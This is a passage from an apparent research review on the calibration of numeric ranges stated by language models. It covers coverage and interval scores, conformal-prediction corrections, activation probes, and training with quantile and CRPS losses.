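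Qin and Andriushchenko found that background text generally improved coverage and interval scores, and access to a news search improved them further. The search helped open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. They infer that weaker models mainly lack information. That would make the centers less accurate, but they don't report median error or interval width with and without search.

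Two of the stronger models had lower coverage with search. GPT-5.1 reached 76–78% with background text alone, depending on its reasoning effort, and 74.6% with search. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70–73% to 68.0%. These drops are small, but they could mean the articles made the models overconfident, even if their medians improved.

#### Web search

Hobor and colleagues ran a small web search experiment with 25 questions from each of their four sources. The models could make up to five searches per question at low reasoning effort. Their estimates with search were closer to the truth than their original ones only 39.8% of the time, a significant decline (p = 0.009). The median absolute error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that comparison covers only 32 questions and could be due to chance.

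Search therefore made the centers worse overall. Hobor and colleagues don't report width or coverage for this experiment, so we don't know how search affected the width of the ranges.

Search was difficult for these questions because the statistics don't appear in published sources. A model looking for how common a condition is in a particular subgroup would find figures for other groups or other years, and might rely on them too much. Search did worst on NHANES, where it improved only 25% of the estimates.

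Hobor and colleagues suggest that search hurts models that are already accurate and helps those with gaps in their knowledge. Sonnet doesn't fit this well. Search made its estimates much worse, even though its median error in the main experiment at low effort was 80% of the true value, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet may have been the more accurate of the two on the small set of matched questions, however.

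#### Hints that contained the answer

Some of the largest gains in coverage came from hints meant to mislead the models. Bahaj and colleagues added a phrase such as "the textbook shows that answer is", followed by a random range. With the plain prompt, these hints raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FinQA from 18% to between 45% and 50%, depending on the wording, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 6% to between 36% and 38%.

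The hints helped because Bahaj and colleagues generated the ranges around the correct answers, as they acknowledge. On MMLU, where GPT-4o-mini already knew many of the answers, its coverage stayed about the same or fell by up to four points. The FinQA result shows how much a rough idea of where the answer lies can help a model that doesn't have one. But a model could have copied the hint's bounds, so the gain may come partly from a change in width.

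### Why a confidence percentage isn't a width

Much of the earlier work on prompting for uncertainty concerns verbalized confidence rather than numeric ranges. The model answers a question and then gives the percent chance that its answer is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic problems. Tian and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied ways to get these percentages by prompting alone.

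Plain prompts usually produce confidence percentages between 80% and 100%, according to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025). It found that models were less overconfident when asked for their confidence without having to produce an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect on multiple-choice questions, where the percentages for the four options should add up to 100%. The totals were between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented the answers as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented them as the user's.

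A confidence percentage is meaningful when an answer is simply right or wrong. For Montréal's population, "4.76 million, 80% confident" could mean that the model is 80% sure of being within 10,000 people or within half a million. The first would imply a very narrow 90% range and the second a very wide one. Without a margin of error, we couldn't tell how wide the model's ranges should be even if its percentages were perfectly calibrated. We also couldn't tell from the percentages whether its wrong answers were too high or too low.

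#### Fixing the margin and asking for the confidence

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) set the margins of error for the models. In their LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the true probability for any guess.

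The centers were nearly as good as possible. The best possible guesses would have been within the margin 56.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for five models marketed for reasoning and 52.8% for six ordinary chat models. But the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, almost exactly their actual success rate, while the chat models' was 66.5%.

The chat models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty far less than the reasoning models did. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as the best achievable probability fell. This slope would be 0 for a calibrated model and about 1 for a model that made good guesses but gave the same confidence every time. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models, and was 0.996 for Claude 3 Haiku.

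This is unusually clear evidence that models with almost equally good centers can differ greatly in how well they judge uncertainty. It doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the two groups contain different models and the prompt asked all of them to reason step by step. Life expectancy is also an easy subject, since published tables give the right spread.

### Is a request for a range heard as a request for a useful answer?

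Research on people offers a possible reason why ranges are so narrow. Yaniv and Foster argue that an estimate is part of a conversation, in which the speaker tries to be informative as well as accurate. A forecast of 2–20% inflation is likely to be right but too wide to be useful. Speakers also have a more immediate incentive to be informative, because listeners can tell right away whether an answer is informative but may not learn until much later whether it was accurate.

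They illustrate the drawback of calibration with someone whose natural estimate of the US population is 200 to 260 million. Among students asked for 95% ranges, the best-calibrated one would have needed ranges five times as wide, which turns this estimate into 80 to 380 million. The median student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide, which would put the upper bound at 740 million and the lower bound below zero. Students told them that such answers would be worthless.

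People may hear "give a 90% range" as an ordinary request for a good estimate and pay little attention to the 90%. If so, a narrow range doesn't show that they believe the truth is almost certainly inside it. A model could have learned the same habit from human text, and preference training could strengthen it.

This doesn't excuse the narrow ranges. Someone who asks for a 90% range has already decided how much precision to give up, so a person or model that gives a 60% range hasn't provided what was asked for. A hospital that orders supplies using that range will run short more often than it planned to, whatever the reason for the mistake. Defenders of the account can reply that experiments seldom give people a reason to abandon a habit that works well in conversation. Paying people for 90% coverage wouldn't fix this, because they could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that was certain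 to miss. The interval score discourages this strategy by penalizing width, so a prompt that explained the score to a model would be a fairer test.

The evidence from models fits the account only in part. The account correctly predicts the behavior of the small models whose coverage stayed flat as the requested level rose. But the models Qin and Andriushchenko tested did respond to the level, though not enough. Flat coverage also has other possible causes, such as rounding to powers of ten.

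LifeEval is more informative because it fixes the margin, so a model can't make its answer look more useful by narrowing it. If such narrowing were the only cause of overconfidence, the overconfidence should disappear on LifeEval. On average, it did for the reasoning models. But across all the models, the average confidence of being within one year was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. If the models' beliefs were normally distributed, that would imply a standard deviation of about 3 years instead of 12.

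A model with such a narrow belief would be almost certain that its answer was within 20 years, yet the models were underconfident on the easier versions. Their confidence changed too little with the margin, much as the small models' ranges changed too little with the requested confidence level. A tendency to give informative answers can't explain this, so at least some models also have trouble connecting probabilities with distances.

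A direct test would be to collect a model's 90% ranges and ask it, in a new session, how likely each one is to contain the truth. Given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, the prompt should present each range as someone else's. Suppose the ranges contain the truth about 60% of the time. If the model answered about 60%, it would have judged the uncertainty correctly but still written ranges that were too narrow. If it answered 90%, its judgment itself would be wrong, and rewording the request for a range would be less likely to help.

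## Does a model carry a better estimate of spread than the one it states?

Some of what a model computes but leaves out of its answer might indicate its likely error better than the range it states. Researchers have looked at three sources: the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, its activations (the numbers each layer of its network computes as it processes text), and the full distribution it describes when asked for one.

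An estimate of spread is better than the stated range only if it matches the size of the model's errors more closely. Matching how much the model's answers vary isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Ranges from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues tried building ranges from the token probabilities of GPT-4o-mini, the only one of their three commercial models whose provider reveals enough of these probabilities. They asked it to answer each Fermi question with a single integer, the exponent of the nearest power of ten, and collected the 20 most probable first tokens. They rescaled the integers' probabilities to sum to 100%, selected the most probable integers until their total passed the nominal level, and took the bounds from those integers.

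Suppose the model gives 60% to 10^5, 25% to 10^6, 10% to 10^4 and 5% to 10^12. The first three add up to 95%, so the 90% range runs from 10^4 to 10^6. A 99% range must also include 10^12, so it runs from 10^4 to 10^12 and includes five powers of ten that the model gave no probability.

Epstein and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities with a temperature T, raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the four in the example become 43%, 28%, 17% and 12%, so even the 90% range extends to 10^12. They chose one temperature for all confidence levels, using 500 separate questions with known answers.

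| Nominal level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated ranges | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage came much closer to the nominal level in all three cases, but the interval score got 19% worse at 90%. If errors were normal and the centers right on average, raising coverage from 63% to 85% would take ranges 1.6 times as wide and improve the score by 27%. The method must have widened the ranges by far more than a factor of 1.6, or made the remaining misses fall farther outside them.

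The scores give a rough idea of how much wider the ranges from token probabilities were than the stated ones. If the ranges were identical at 90% and 95%, doubling the 90% score and subtracting the 95% score would leave exactly the average width, because the penalty for a miss is twice as large at 95%. This gives 0.3 powers of ten for the stated ranges and 13.9 for the ranges from token probabilities. The ranges did change between the two levels, so neither figure is accurate, but the gap suggests that stray exponents like the 10^12 in the example made some ranges enormous.

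Epstein and colleagues probably made this worse by choosing the temperature with the lowest interval score averaged over the levels. The 99% scores dominate that average because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%. A temperature that suits the 99% ranges can therefore widen the 90% ranges too much, adding more to their score through width than it removes through fewer misses.

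The centers may have changed too, because the prompt for stated ranges allowed brief reasoning, while the token probabilities come from an immediate answer. OpenAI's tokenizer normally splits a minus sign from the digits after it, so the first token is the same for 10^−3 and 10^−9, and the paper doesn't explain how the method handles such answers.

This is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini has a better estimate of spread than it states. In its favor, coverage depended somewhat more on the requested level when the ranges came from token probabilities. It rose by five points between the 90% and 99% levels, compared with one point for the stated ranges and nine for perfect ones. But some of the width came from the temperature, which Epstein and colleagues fitted to true answers. A fairer comparison would give the stated ranges one fitted correction too.

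### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues also have a theory of why stated ranges are too narrow, which they call the "perception tunnel". They assume that everything a model can recall and work out implies a full distribution for the answer, but that the model perceives only a slice of it in each query. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its starting point is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 − β. The model then treats the slice as the whole distribution and calculates the bounds correctly from it.

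For a range with nominal level 1 − α, the model leaves out a share α/2 of the slice at each end and keeps 1 − α of it. The slice itself holds only β of the total probability. If the full distribution is right, the range therefore contains the truth with probability:

coverage = β(1 − α)

Even a 100% range would contain the true value only a fraction β of the time, so coverage levels off as the nominal level rises. With β = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The actual coverage of GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges was 63%, 59% and 64%.

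The match is fair, but β = 0.65 is the value that best fits these three figures, so only the pattern across levels tests the theory. Under the theory, coverage should have risen by about six points between the 90% and 99% levels, but it rose by one. A constant coverage of 62% fits the figures slightly better.

Other results are mixed. The theory predicts that the shortfall in coverage grows in proportion to the nominal level. With β = 0.8, for instance, it would be 16 points at 80%, 18 at 90% and 19 at 95%. This fits the growing shortfall that Qin and Andriushchenko found in three larger models. The theory also implies that coverage can't exceed the nominal level, since β is at most 1. But in the study by Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's 60% ranges on MMLU had 69% coverage, though exam questions are a poor test here too.

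#### Moving centers

A random slice affects the center of the range as well as its width. Suppose the full distribution is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the correct 90% range is 84 to 116. With β = 0.65, a query based on the middle slice gives 92 to 108, one based on the lowest slice gives 82 to 103, and one based on the highest gives 97 to 118. The model's median would vary between about 95 and 105.

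Coverage can't show whether this happens, because β(1 − α) doesn't depend on where the slice falls. Coverage would be the same if the slice were always the middle one, in which case the model's centers wouldn't move, or always the lowest one, in which case they would be consistently too low.

Asking the same question repeatedly would distinguish these cases. If the slices move at random, it would also recover the correct bounds. In the example, the lower bound falls at a random level of the full distribution, anywhere from 3.25% to 38.25%. The 5th percentile of many such bounds is at 3.25% plus a twentieth of the 35-point gap, which is 5%, where the lower bound of a 90% range belongs. In general, αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2, so a tester doesn't need to know β. By the same argument, the 95th percentile of the upper bounds is the correct upper bound.

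Averaging the bounds would still leave the range far too narrow. In the example, the average lower bound is about 91, when it should be 84.

Epstein and colleagues prove that pooling the bounds this way works under their assumptions, but they don't report trying it on a model. Because of the cost, they dropped a different method that also needed many samples. Bahaj and colleagues asked every question five times at each level, so their raw answers would allow a rough test of pooling.

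The prediction is most striking for models with very low coverage. Hobor and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's 95% ranges contained the truth 9.5% of the time, which implies a β of 0.10. Slices that small would be scattered across the distribution, and two ranges for the same question would fail to overlap about 80% of the time. If Haiku gave nearly the same range on every attempt, a moving slice couldn't explain its low coverage.

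Repeating the question also can't correct errors in the full distribution. If the distribution is centered far from the truth, pooling the answers only recovers its bounds.

#### Can reasoning create the tunnel?

Epstein and colleagues expect a model's own reasoning to have a similar effect. They measure this as the average drop in the entropy of the possible answers (how spread out their probabilities are) when they take the reasoning as given.

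This average fall in entropy can never be negative, whatever the reasoning contains. A correct calculation that settles the answer reduces the entropy just as an arbitrary assumption does, so the fall alone isn't a sign of overconfidence. A tester would have to check whether the errors shrink by as much as the spread to tell the two apart.

### Reading the spread from activations

Piskorz and colleagues tried to predict the spread of a model's answers before it began writing one. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 series of 3 to 40 numbers, such as points on a noisy sine wave, and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the quantiles of those 100 samples from the activations in Llama's last eight layers at the end of the series.

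Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so its first token doesn't show whether the answer will be 4 or 4,000. The probe still identified the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the mean or median of the samples with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series.

The probe also recovered the spread. Its 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of Llama's samples, depending on the scale of the data, and its 50% ranges contained between 48% and 53%. Results were similar for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the 90% ranges contained slightly too few of the samples, 87% to 89%.

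The probe can have good coverage over the whole dataset and still get individual ranges wrong. On the series between −1 and 1, its median was off by an average of 0.05, but its 5th and 95th percentiles were off by 0.40, a fifth of the full scale. Some of the error at the percentiles is sampling noise, since only about five of the 100 samples lie beyond each one.

As further evidence, Piskorz and colleagues report a strong correlation between the predicted and actual interquartile ranges (the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile). But they divide each range by its median, and many of these medians are close to zero. Dividing by numbers that small can inflate the correlation, just as dividing by the true value can.

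The probe worked less well on unfamiliar data. On real series such as airline passengers and US births, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the samples when it was trained on other series from the same datasets. Coverage fell to 82.1% for datasets not used in training, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series. It had evidently learned some relationships specific to its training data.

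#### The samples aren't the truth

In all these tests, the probe's target is the spread of Llama's own samples, so even an accurate probe will give ranges that are too narrow if the samples vary too little for the size of Llama's errors. If the samples are centered in the wrong place, the probe's ranges will be as well.

Piskorz and colleagues compare only the probe's point estimates with the true next value. They don't report how often its ranges contained that value. The probe's mean and the mean of Llama's samples, which the probe imitates, had the same mean squared error, 0.056. The probe is much faster, taking 0.03 seconds compared with 1.6 seconds for a single sample.

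*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after a model's answer explain 38% of the variation in its stated confidence that token probabilities don't account for. This result has a similar limitation, because the activations predict the confidence a model will state, which may differ from how often it is right.

#### Training a probe on true answers

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained a linear model to predict true figures from the activations of open-weight models, but only to estimate the center. They gave the open-weight models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". So that the linear model couldn't rely on memorized local conditions, they tested it on counties in states it hadn't trained on.

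For common statistics such as population, the language models' written answers were at least as good as the linear model's estimates. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model was much better. Its estimates had a higher rank correlation with the true values than the written answers did, by an average of 0.16 across the statistics for US counties and companies, for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The written answers often clustered on a few values, while the linear model's estimates varied more smoothly.

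These models evidently contained information about the figures that their answers didn't reflect. The linear model was trained on the true values, so it could have corrected a consistent shift. But a shift doesn't affect rank correlation, so the improvement must have come from ordering the counties better.

The same approach could test for unused information about spread. A tester would train a probe on the model's activations to predict quantiles of the true answer, using the pinball loss, and check its ranges on new questions. If the probe gave wider ranges to the questions where the model's errors were larger, that would show that the activations contain some information about difficulty. Good average width would not be enough, because the probe could learn that from the typical error on its training questions. Comparing the probe's widths with the model's stated widths would then show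 whether the stated ranges omit this information.

### Describing a distribution

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five distributions, comparing how well it described them with how well it sampled from them. When they told the model to choose options with given probabilities, its choices over 200 calls had an average distance of 0.52 from the target. They tried seven other prompts, including one that took the model through a sampling procedure step by step. Six reduced the distance only to between 0.43 and 0.50, and one made no difference. But when they asked the model to write out the probabilities, the distance was 0.03. They calculated that distance by having ordinary software draw 200 samples from the probabilities the model wrote, and even exactly correct probabilities would produce a distance of about that size by chance.

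Asking for a list of 20 samples in one reply also gave a distance of 0.03, but GPT-4o wasn't drawing them at random. It put the items in almost the same order every time, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. The failure returned when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, apparently because the model could no longer count out the right number of each option.

They call this a split between what a model "knows" and what it "does", and they also found it in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this is very limited evidence about a model's own uncertainty, because the prompt stated the target. A model that reads "70% A, 30% B" and writes those figures back has shown only that it can copy them.

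#### Other people's spread

Copying is a less convincing explanation for the results of a second experiment. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, each with five options. Its average distance from the real results was 0.22 when it described the distribution directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, one at a time.

Here, the model did have to know something that wasn't in the prompt. But it described how much people disagree, not how unsure it was of its estimates. It might estimate that 30% of Americans strongly agree with a statement when the true share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The description leaves out that range, which is the model's uncertainty. A distance of 0.22 means that the model put 22% of the answers under the wrong options, and its description didn't indicate how large that error might be.

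A stated range describes a distribution in a single reply. The distributions that Renda and colleagues collected for company finances were only about half as wide as they should have been. If a model's ability to describe a known distribution carried over to its own uncertainty, these descriptions should have been much better.

#### Can a model describe its own answers?

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (2025), Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues tested whether models can summarize the range of answers they would give to a question. A good summary might say that the answer is probably Paris but could be Marseille. To score a summary, they hid a word in another answer from the same model and had a second model guess it, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses should agree.

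Even reasoning models had trouble describing their own distributions directly. They did much better when they were given a sample of their own answers to summarize. This suggests that the difficulty is knowing what the other answers would be. The answers were text, however, and a numeric range might be easier to report.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of self-knowledge on a simpler task. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two choices and measured how often each model picked each one after reasoning. They also asked the models to predict those choices without reasoning. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were.

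The two results are compatible, because predicting a choice between two options is much easier than summarizing every answer a model might give. Neither result involves answers that could be too high or too low. A model that predicted its own numeric answers perfectly could still state the wrong width if those answers varied too little relative to its errors.

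## Can the width be repaired while the center is left alone?

A tester who has held out some questions with known answers can resize a model's ranges without retraining the model or changing its estimates. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses the errors on those questions to work out how far to extend the ranges for new questions. Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. both brought coverage close to the nominal level this way. Widening can also make up for misplaced centers, so these results don't show that width was the original fault.

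### Conformal prediction with nine questions

Suppose a model gives 80% ranges for nine questions with known answers, all in the same units. In Epstein and colleagues' version, the tester first scores each range by how far the truth lies outside it. A range of 40 to 60 scores 5 if the truth is 65. If the truth is inside the range, the score is the negative of the distance to the nearer bound, so the same range scores −3 if the truth is 57.

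Suppose the nine scores, in order, are −6, −4, −3, −1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20. The ranges contained the truth on only four of the nine questions. The tester multiplies the nominal level by one more than the number of questions, rounding up if necessary. Here that gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the tester takes the eighth score, which is also 8, and extends every new range by 8 at both ends. A range of 40 to 60 becomes 32 to 68. If the selected score were negative, the ranges would shrink.

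An extended range contains the truth exactly when its original score was 8 or lower. If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth when all ten scores are sorted from lowest to highest. In the first eight ranks, it is no higher than the selected score, so the extended range has an 80% chance of containing the truth. This argument doesn't assume normally distributed errors or accurate estimates.

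Higher nominal levels need more questions. For a 95% range, the formula would require a tenth score, but there are only nine. The minimum is 19 questions for 95% and 99 for 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each group of 95% ranges, which is slightly too few because using the largest of 15 scores guarantees only 15/16, or about 94%.

### Adding to the width or multiplying it

Epstein and colleagues fitted their correction on 500 Fermi questions and tested it on another 500. The correction extends both ends of every range by the same amount. Since all the bounds and answers are whole powers of ten, the smallest extension turns 10^3 to 10^5 into 10^2 to 10^6.

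Hobor and colleagues multiply the stated widths instead. They calculate the ratio of error to stated width for each held-out question and select one of these ratios, q. The corrected range for a new question extends q times its stated width on either side of the model's estimate. A stated range normally extends only half its width on either side, so by their formula the typical q of 2 to 5 makes the ranges four to ten times as wide, although they describe the expansion as two to five times.

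Suppose a model's estimate is 100 on two questions, with a range of 95 to 105 on the easy one and 50 to 150 on the hard one. Moving each end out by 30 gives 65 to 135 and 20 to 180. Multiplying the widths by four instead gives 80 to 120 and −100 to 300. Multiplying keeps the hard question's range ten times as wide as the easy one's, while adding a fixed amount reduces the ratio to about 2.3.

Multiplying the widths is therefore better if they follow difficulty. If they vary at random, multiplying also enlarges the random differences, and adding is safer. Multiplying also leaves a zero-width range unchanged, and the FermiEval prompt allows such ranges.

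Another drawback of Hobor and colleagues' version is that it makes every range symmetric around the estimate. With q = 2, a range of 10 to 100 around an estimate of 20 becomes −160 to 200. Taking logarithms and scaling each side separately would keep the lower bound positive and the range lopsided.

After the correction, all three commercial models that Epstein and colleagues tested had nearly the right coverage and better interval scores. The table gives the average over the three models, in powers of ten.

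| Nominal level | Interval score, stated ranges | Interval score, corrected ranges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction in the paper's abstract matches only the GPT-4o-mini result at the 99% level. The gain is largest at 99% because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large as at 90%, while the stated ranges missed about as often at both levels.

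Hobor and colleagues' separate corrections brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning setting and data source. They don't report interval scores for the corrected ranges, so we can't tell how much the ranges widened relative to the misses this prevented.

### Why restored coverage doesn't identify the fault

Hobor and colleagues take the improved coverage as confirmation that the overconfidence is systematic and that a correction can remove it. But conformal prediction can restore the coverage of almost any ranges. If a model answered every percentage question with an estimate of 10 and a range of 9 to 11, the method would widen those ranges until they contained 95% of the true values, even though the model's answers didn't depend on the questions.

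In the earlier example, the ranges have the right width but their centers are 1.25 standard deviations too low. A tester who only widens the ranges has to extend them 2.53 standard deviations on either side of the center to reach 90% coverage. If the tester raised the centers instead, 1.645 would be enough. After widening, nearly all the remaining misses are still above the ranges.

This could have happened with the health percentages, which the models seemed to underestimate. Hobor and colleagues' correction extends the ranges equally far up and down, but if part of the error is a consistent shift, few of the true values lie in the part added below.

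A better interval score doesn't identify the fault either. The table shows expected scores for three models that all start with 65% coverage, assuming normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Fault in the 90% ranges | As stated | Widened only | Centers moved, then resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 times the right width | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Centers too low by 0.5, and 0.64 times the right width | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
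| Centers too low by 1.25, with the right width | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Widening the ranges without moving their centers improves the three scores by 27%, 27% and 24%. The 25% improvement on FermiEval at the 90% level could therefore come from any of these faults, although the errors on FermiEval are far from normally distributed.

### A test for shifted centers

The last two columns of the table suggest a test. A tester fits two corrections on the held-out questions. One only multiplies the widths, and the other shifts all the centers by the same amount before multiplying the widths. The tester then applies both to new questions and compares their average interval scores. If shifting the centers clearly improves the score, the centers were consistently too high or too low.

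The comparison has to use new questions, because the second correction has an extra number to fit and would nearly always look at least as good on the questions used to fit it. For positive quantities of different sizes, the tester should take logarithms first, so that the shift changes every estimate by the same percentage. It also makes sense to fit each topic separately, since opposite shifts on two topics would cancel out. A small shift could still go unnoticed, because correcting a shift of 0.5 in the table improves the score only from 4.6 to 4.1.

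No published study appears to have run this test on ranges that language models state. Epstein and colleagues could run it on their existing data, using midpoints as centers, and Hobor and colleagues already have a stated estimate for every range.

One method in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a similar correction to models that grade text. It predicts the human score as α + β × the model's score, with random errors of standard deviation σ. Here α raises or lowers all the scores, β increases or reduces the differences between them, and σ sets the width of the range.

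The slope β could also be useful for numeric estimates, since Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the most extreme Fermi estimates needed to move towards the middle. Moving every center by the same amount can't do that.

*Ensemble-Based Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment with Confidence Intervals* (2026) corrects predicted ratings of sound quality by fitting a line to the average ratings and then rescaling the spread around the corrected averages. Several listeners rate each recording, so the method can compare the predicted spread with the actual spread for each one, which isn't possible for a question with one true answer.

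Estimating a shift and a width together can also do harm if the calibration cases are wrong. In one simulation, *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) deliberately uses a calibration procedure that it describes as wrong in Bayesian terms. The procedure moved the mean of a correct distribution from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

### Limits of the corrected ranges

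Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over questions, not for each one, so someone who asks mostly hard questions could get less coverage than the guaranteed average. Fitting a separate correction for each group of questions, such as a topic, helps if the tester knows which groups matter and has enough held-out questions in each. Hobor and colleagues warn that their correction may not work for groups they didn't fit separately.

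Coverage also depends on which questions happen to be held out. With about 30 held-out questions, as in Hobor and colleagues' groups, the method uses the largest ratio. Over many such sets, coverage on new questions would average 97%, but about 4% of the sets would give coverage below 90%.

The new questions also have to resemble the held-out ones. A correction fitted to forecasts from calm months could fail when metal prices jump. A new model version or a different prompt can change the stated ranges, so the tester would have to refit the correction.

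Even ranges with the right coverage can be too wide to use. GPT-4o-mini's corrected 99% ranges on FermiEval had an average interval score of 109. If they had spanned only ten powers of ten on average and missed 1% of the time, the misses would have had to fall about 50 powers of ten outside the range to produce that score. More likely, the ranges were much wider. A range that wide would almost certainly contain the weight of all the ants on Earth, but it would be useless as an estimate.

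*Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example. One method in the paper predicted the price of an Amazon product from the prices of products with similar descriptions. Its quantiles were very well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.01 between each quantile's level and the share of prices below it, but its 95% ranges were on average about six times as wide as the true price. A language model fine-tuned on the same data had a larger gap, 0.042, but its ranges were on average 0.92 times as wide as the price.

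#### Widening by hand

A forecaster without held-out questions can borrow a correction from research on people. In a 1969 experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, about a third of true values fell inside people's 50% ranges. If errors are normally distributed and the centers are right on average, those ranges need to be about 1.56 times as wide to reach 50% coverage.

The forecaster can start with a guess and rough bounds, without adjusting for overconfidence, and then make the range about 1.5 times as wide. For positive quantities, the widening should be on a log scale, so bounds of 20 and 80 become about 14 and 113. The center on that scale stays at 40, so widening doesn't correct a center that is too high or too low.

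Someone who has already allowed for their own overconfidence would widen the range twice if they then applied a correction. Similarly, if a tester fits a correction to a model's ranges and then instructs the model to give wide ranges, the corrected ranges may be too wide.

### Training on scores for whole distributions

Resizing ranges can't make the estimates more accurate, but training can change both the centers and the widths. Vedula and colleagues gave Mistral-7B an output layer that produces 200 quantiles directly, and trained it with the pinball loss on the prices of Amazon products, used cars and boats. They also trained the same model with squared error to produce a single price, which lets us compare the centers.

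The quantile version's medians were more accurate than the single-price version's estimates on all three datasets. The average error fell from 20.8% to 16.9% of the price for Amazon products, from 9.8% to 6.3% for cars and from 24.0% to 21.2% for boats. The average signed error also moved closer to zero on each dataset, for example from −5.4% to 0.2% for cars. Training on quantiles therefore seems to have reduced both the shift and the overall error. The single-price version gave no ranges, so this comparison can't show whether the widths improved.

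#### Rewarding sampled answers

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward based on the CRPS. The model answers each question 12 times, and each answer's reward is how much including it improves the CRPS of the whole set.

In their example, the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error would be lowest for the 8, because it is furthest from the truth. But the CRPS of the three answers together is 0.89, and removing the 8 raises it to 1.25, since both remaining answers are too low. Removing the 3 raises it only to 1.00, so the 8 gets a larger reward than the 3.

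Squared error, by contrast, penalizes any variation between answers. The expected error is lowest when the model gives the average outcome every time, no matter how uncertain the outcome is.

Park and colleagues compared their CRPS reward with ordinary fine-tuning and with a squared-error reward on five tasks, two about computer code and three about molecules. The CRPS reward gave the most accurate centers on all five. For the molecular tasks, the table lists the typical error of the average answer (root mean squared error) and the standard deviation of the sampled answers.

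| Property | Error: fine-tuning, squared-error reward, CRPS reward | Spread: fine-tuning, squared-error reward, CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 0.881, 0.878, 0.871 | 0.171, 0.157, 0.255 |
| Hydration energy | 2.755, 2.561, 2.360 | 0.317, 0.179, 0.311 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.820, 0.822, 0.776 | 0.219, 0.056, 0.128 |

The CRPS reward produced more spread than the squared-error reward on all five tasks, but less than ordinary fine-tuning on four of them. The spread was still much too small for the errors. On the molecular tasks it was 13% to 29% of the typical error, although a few very large errors or a shift could explain part of that gap.

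After rescaling the spread from every method, Park and colleagues found that the coverage of 90% ranges was off by an average of 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, compared with 15 for fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward. This suggests that the CRPS reward made the spread follow the size of the errors more closely, but it doesn't show that training alone gave the spread the right size. On one of the code tasks, predicting how long a program takes to run on a graphics chip, the CRPS reward produced better centers than ordinary fine-tuning, but the spread was so narrow that the CRPS was worse.

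#### Rewarding stated ranges

These experiments trained sampled answers or a special output layer, rather than the ranges that a model writes out. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) also changes the model, by adding a dedicated token for each quantile. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) calculates the CRPS from the probabilities of a number's digits.

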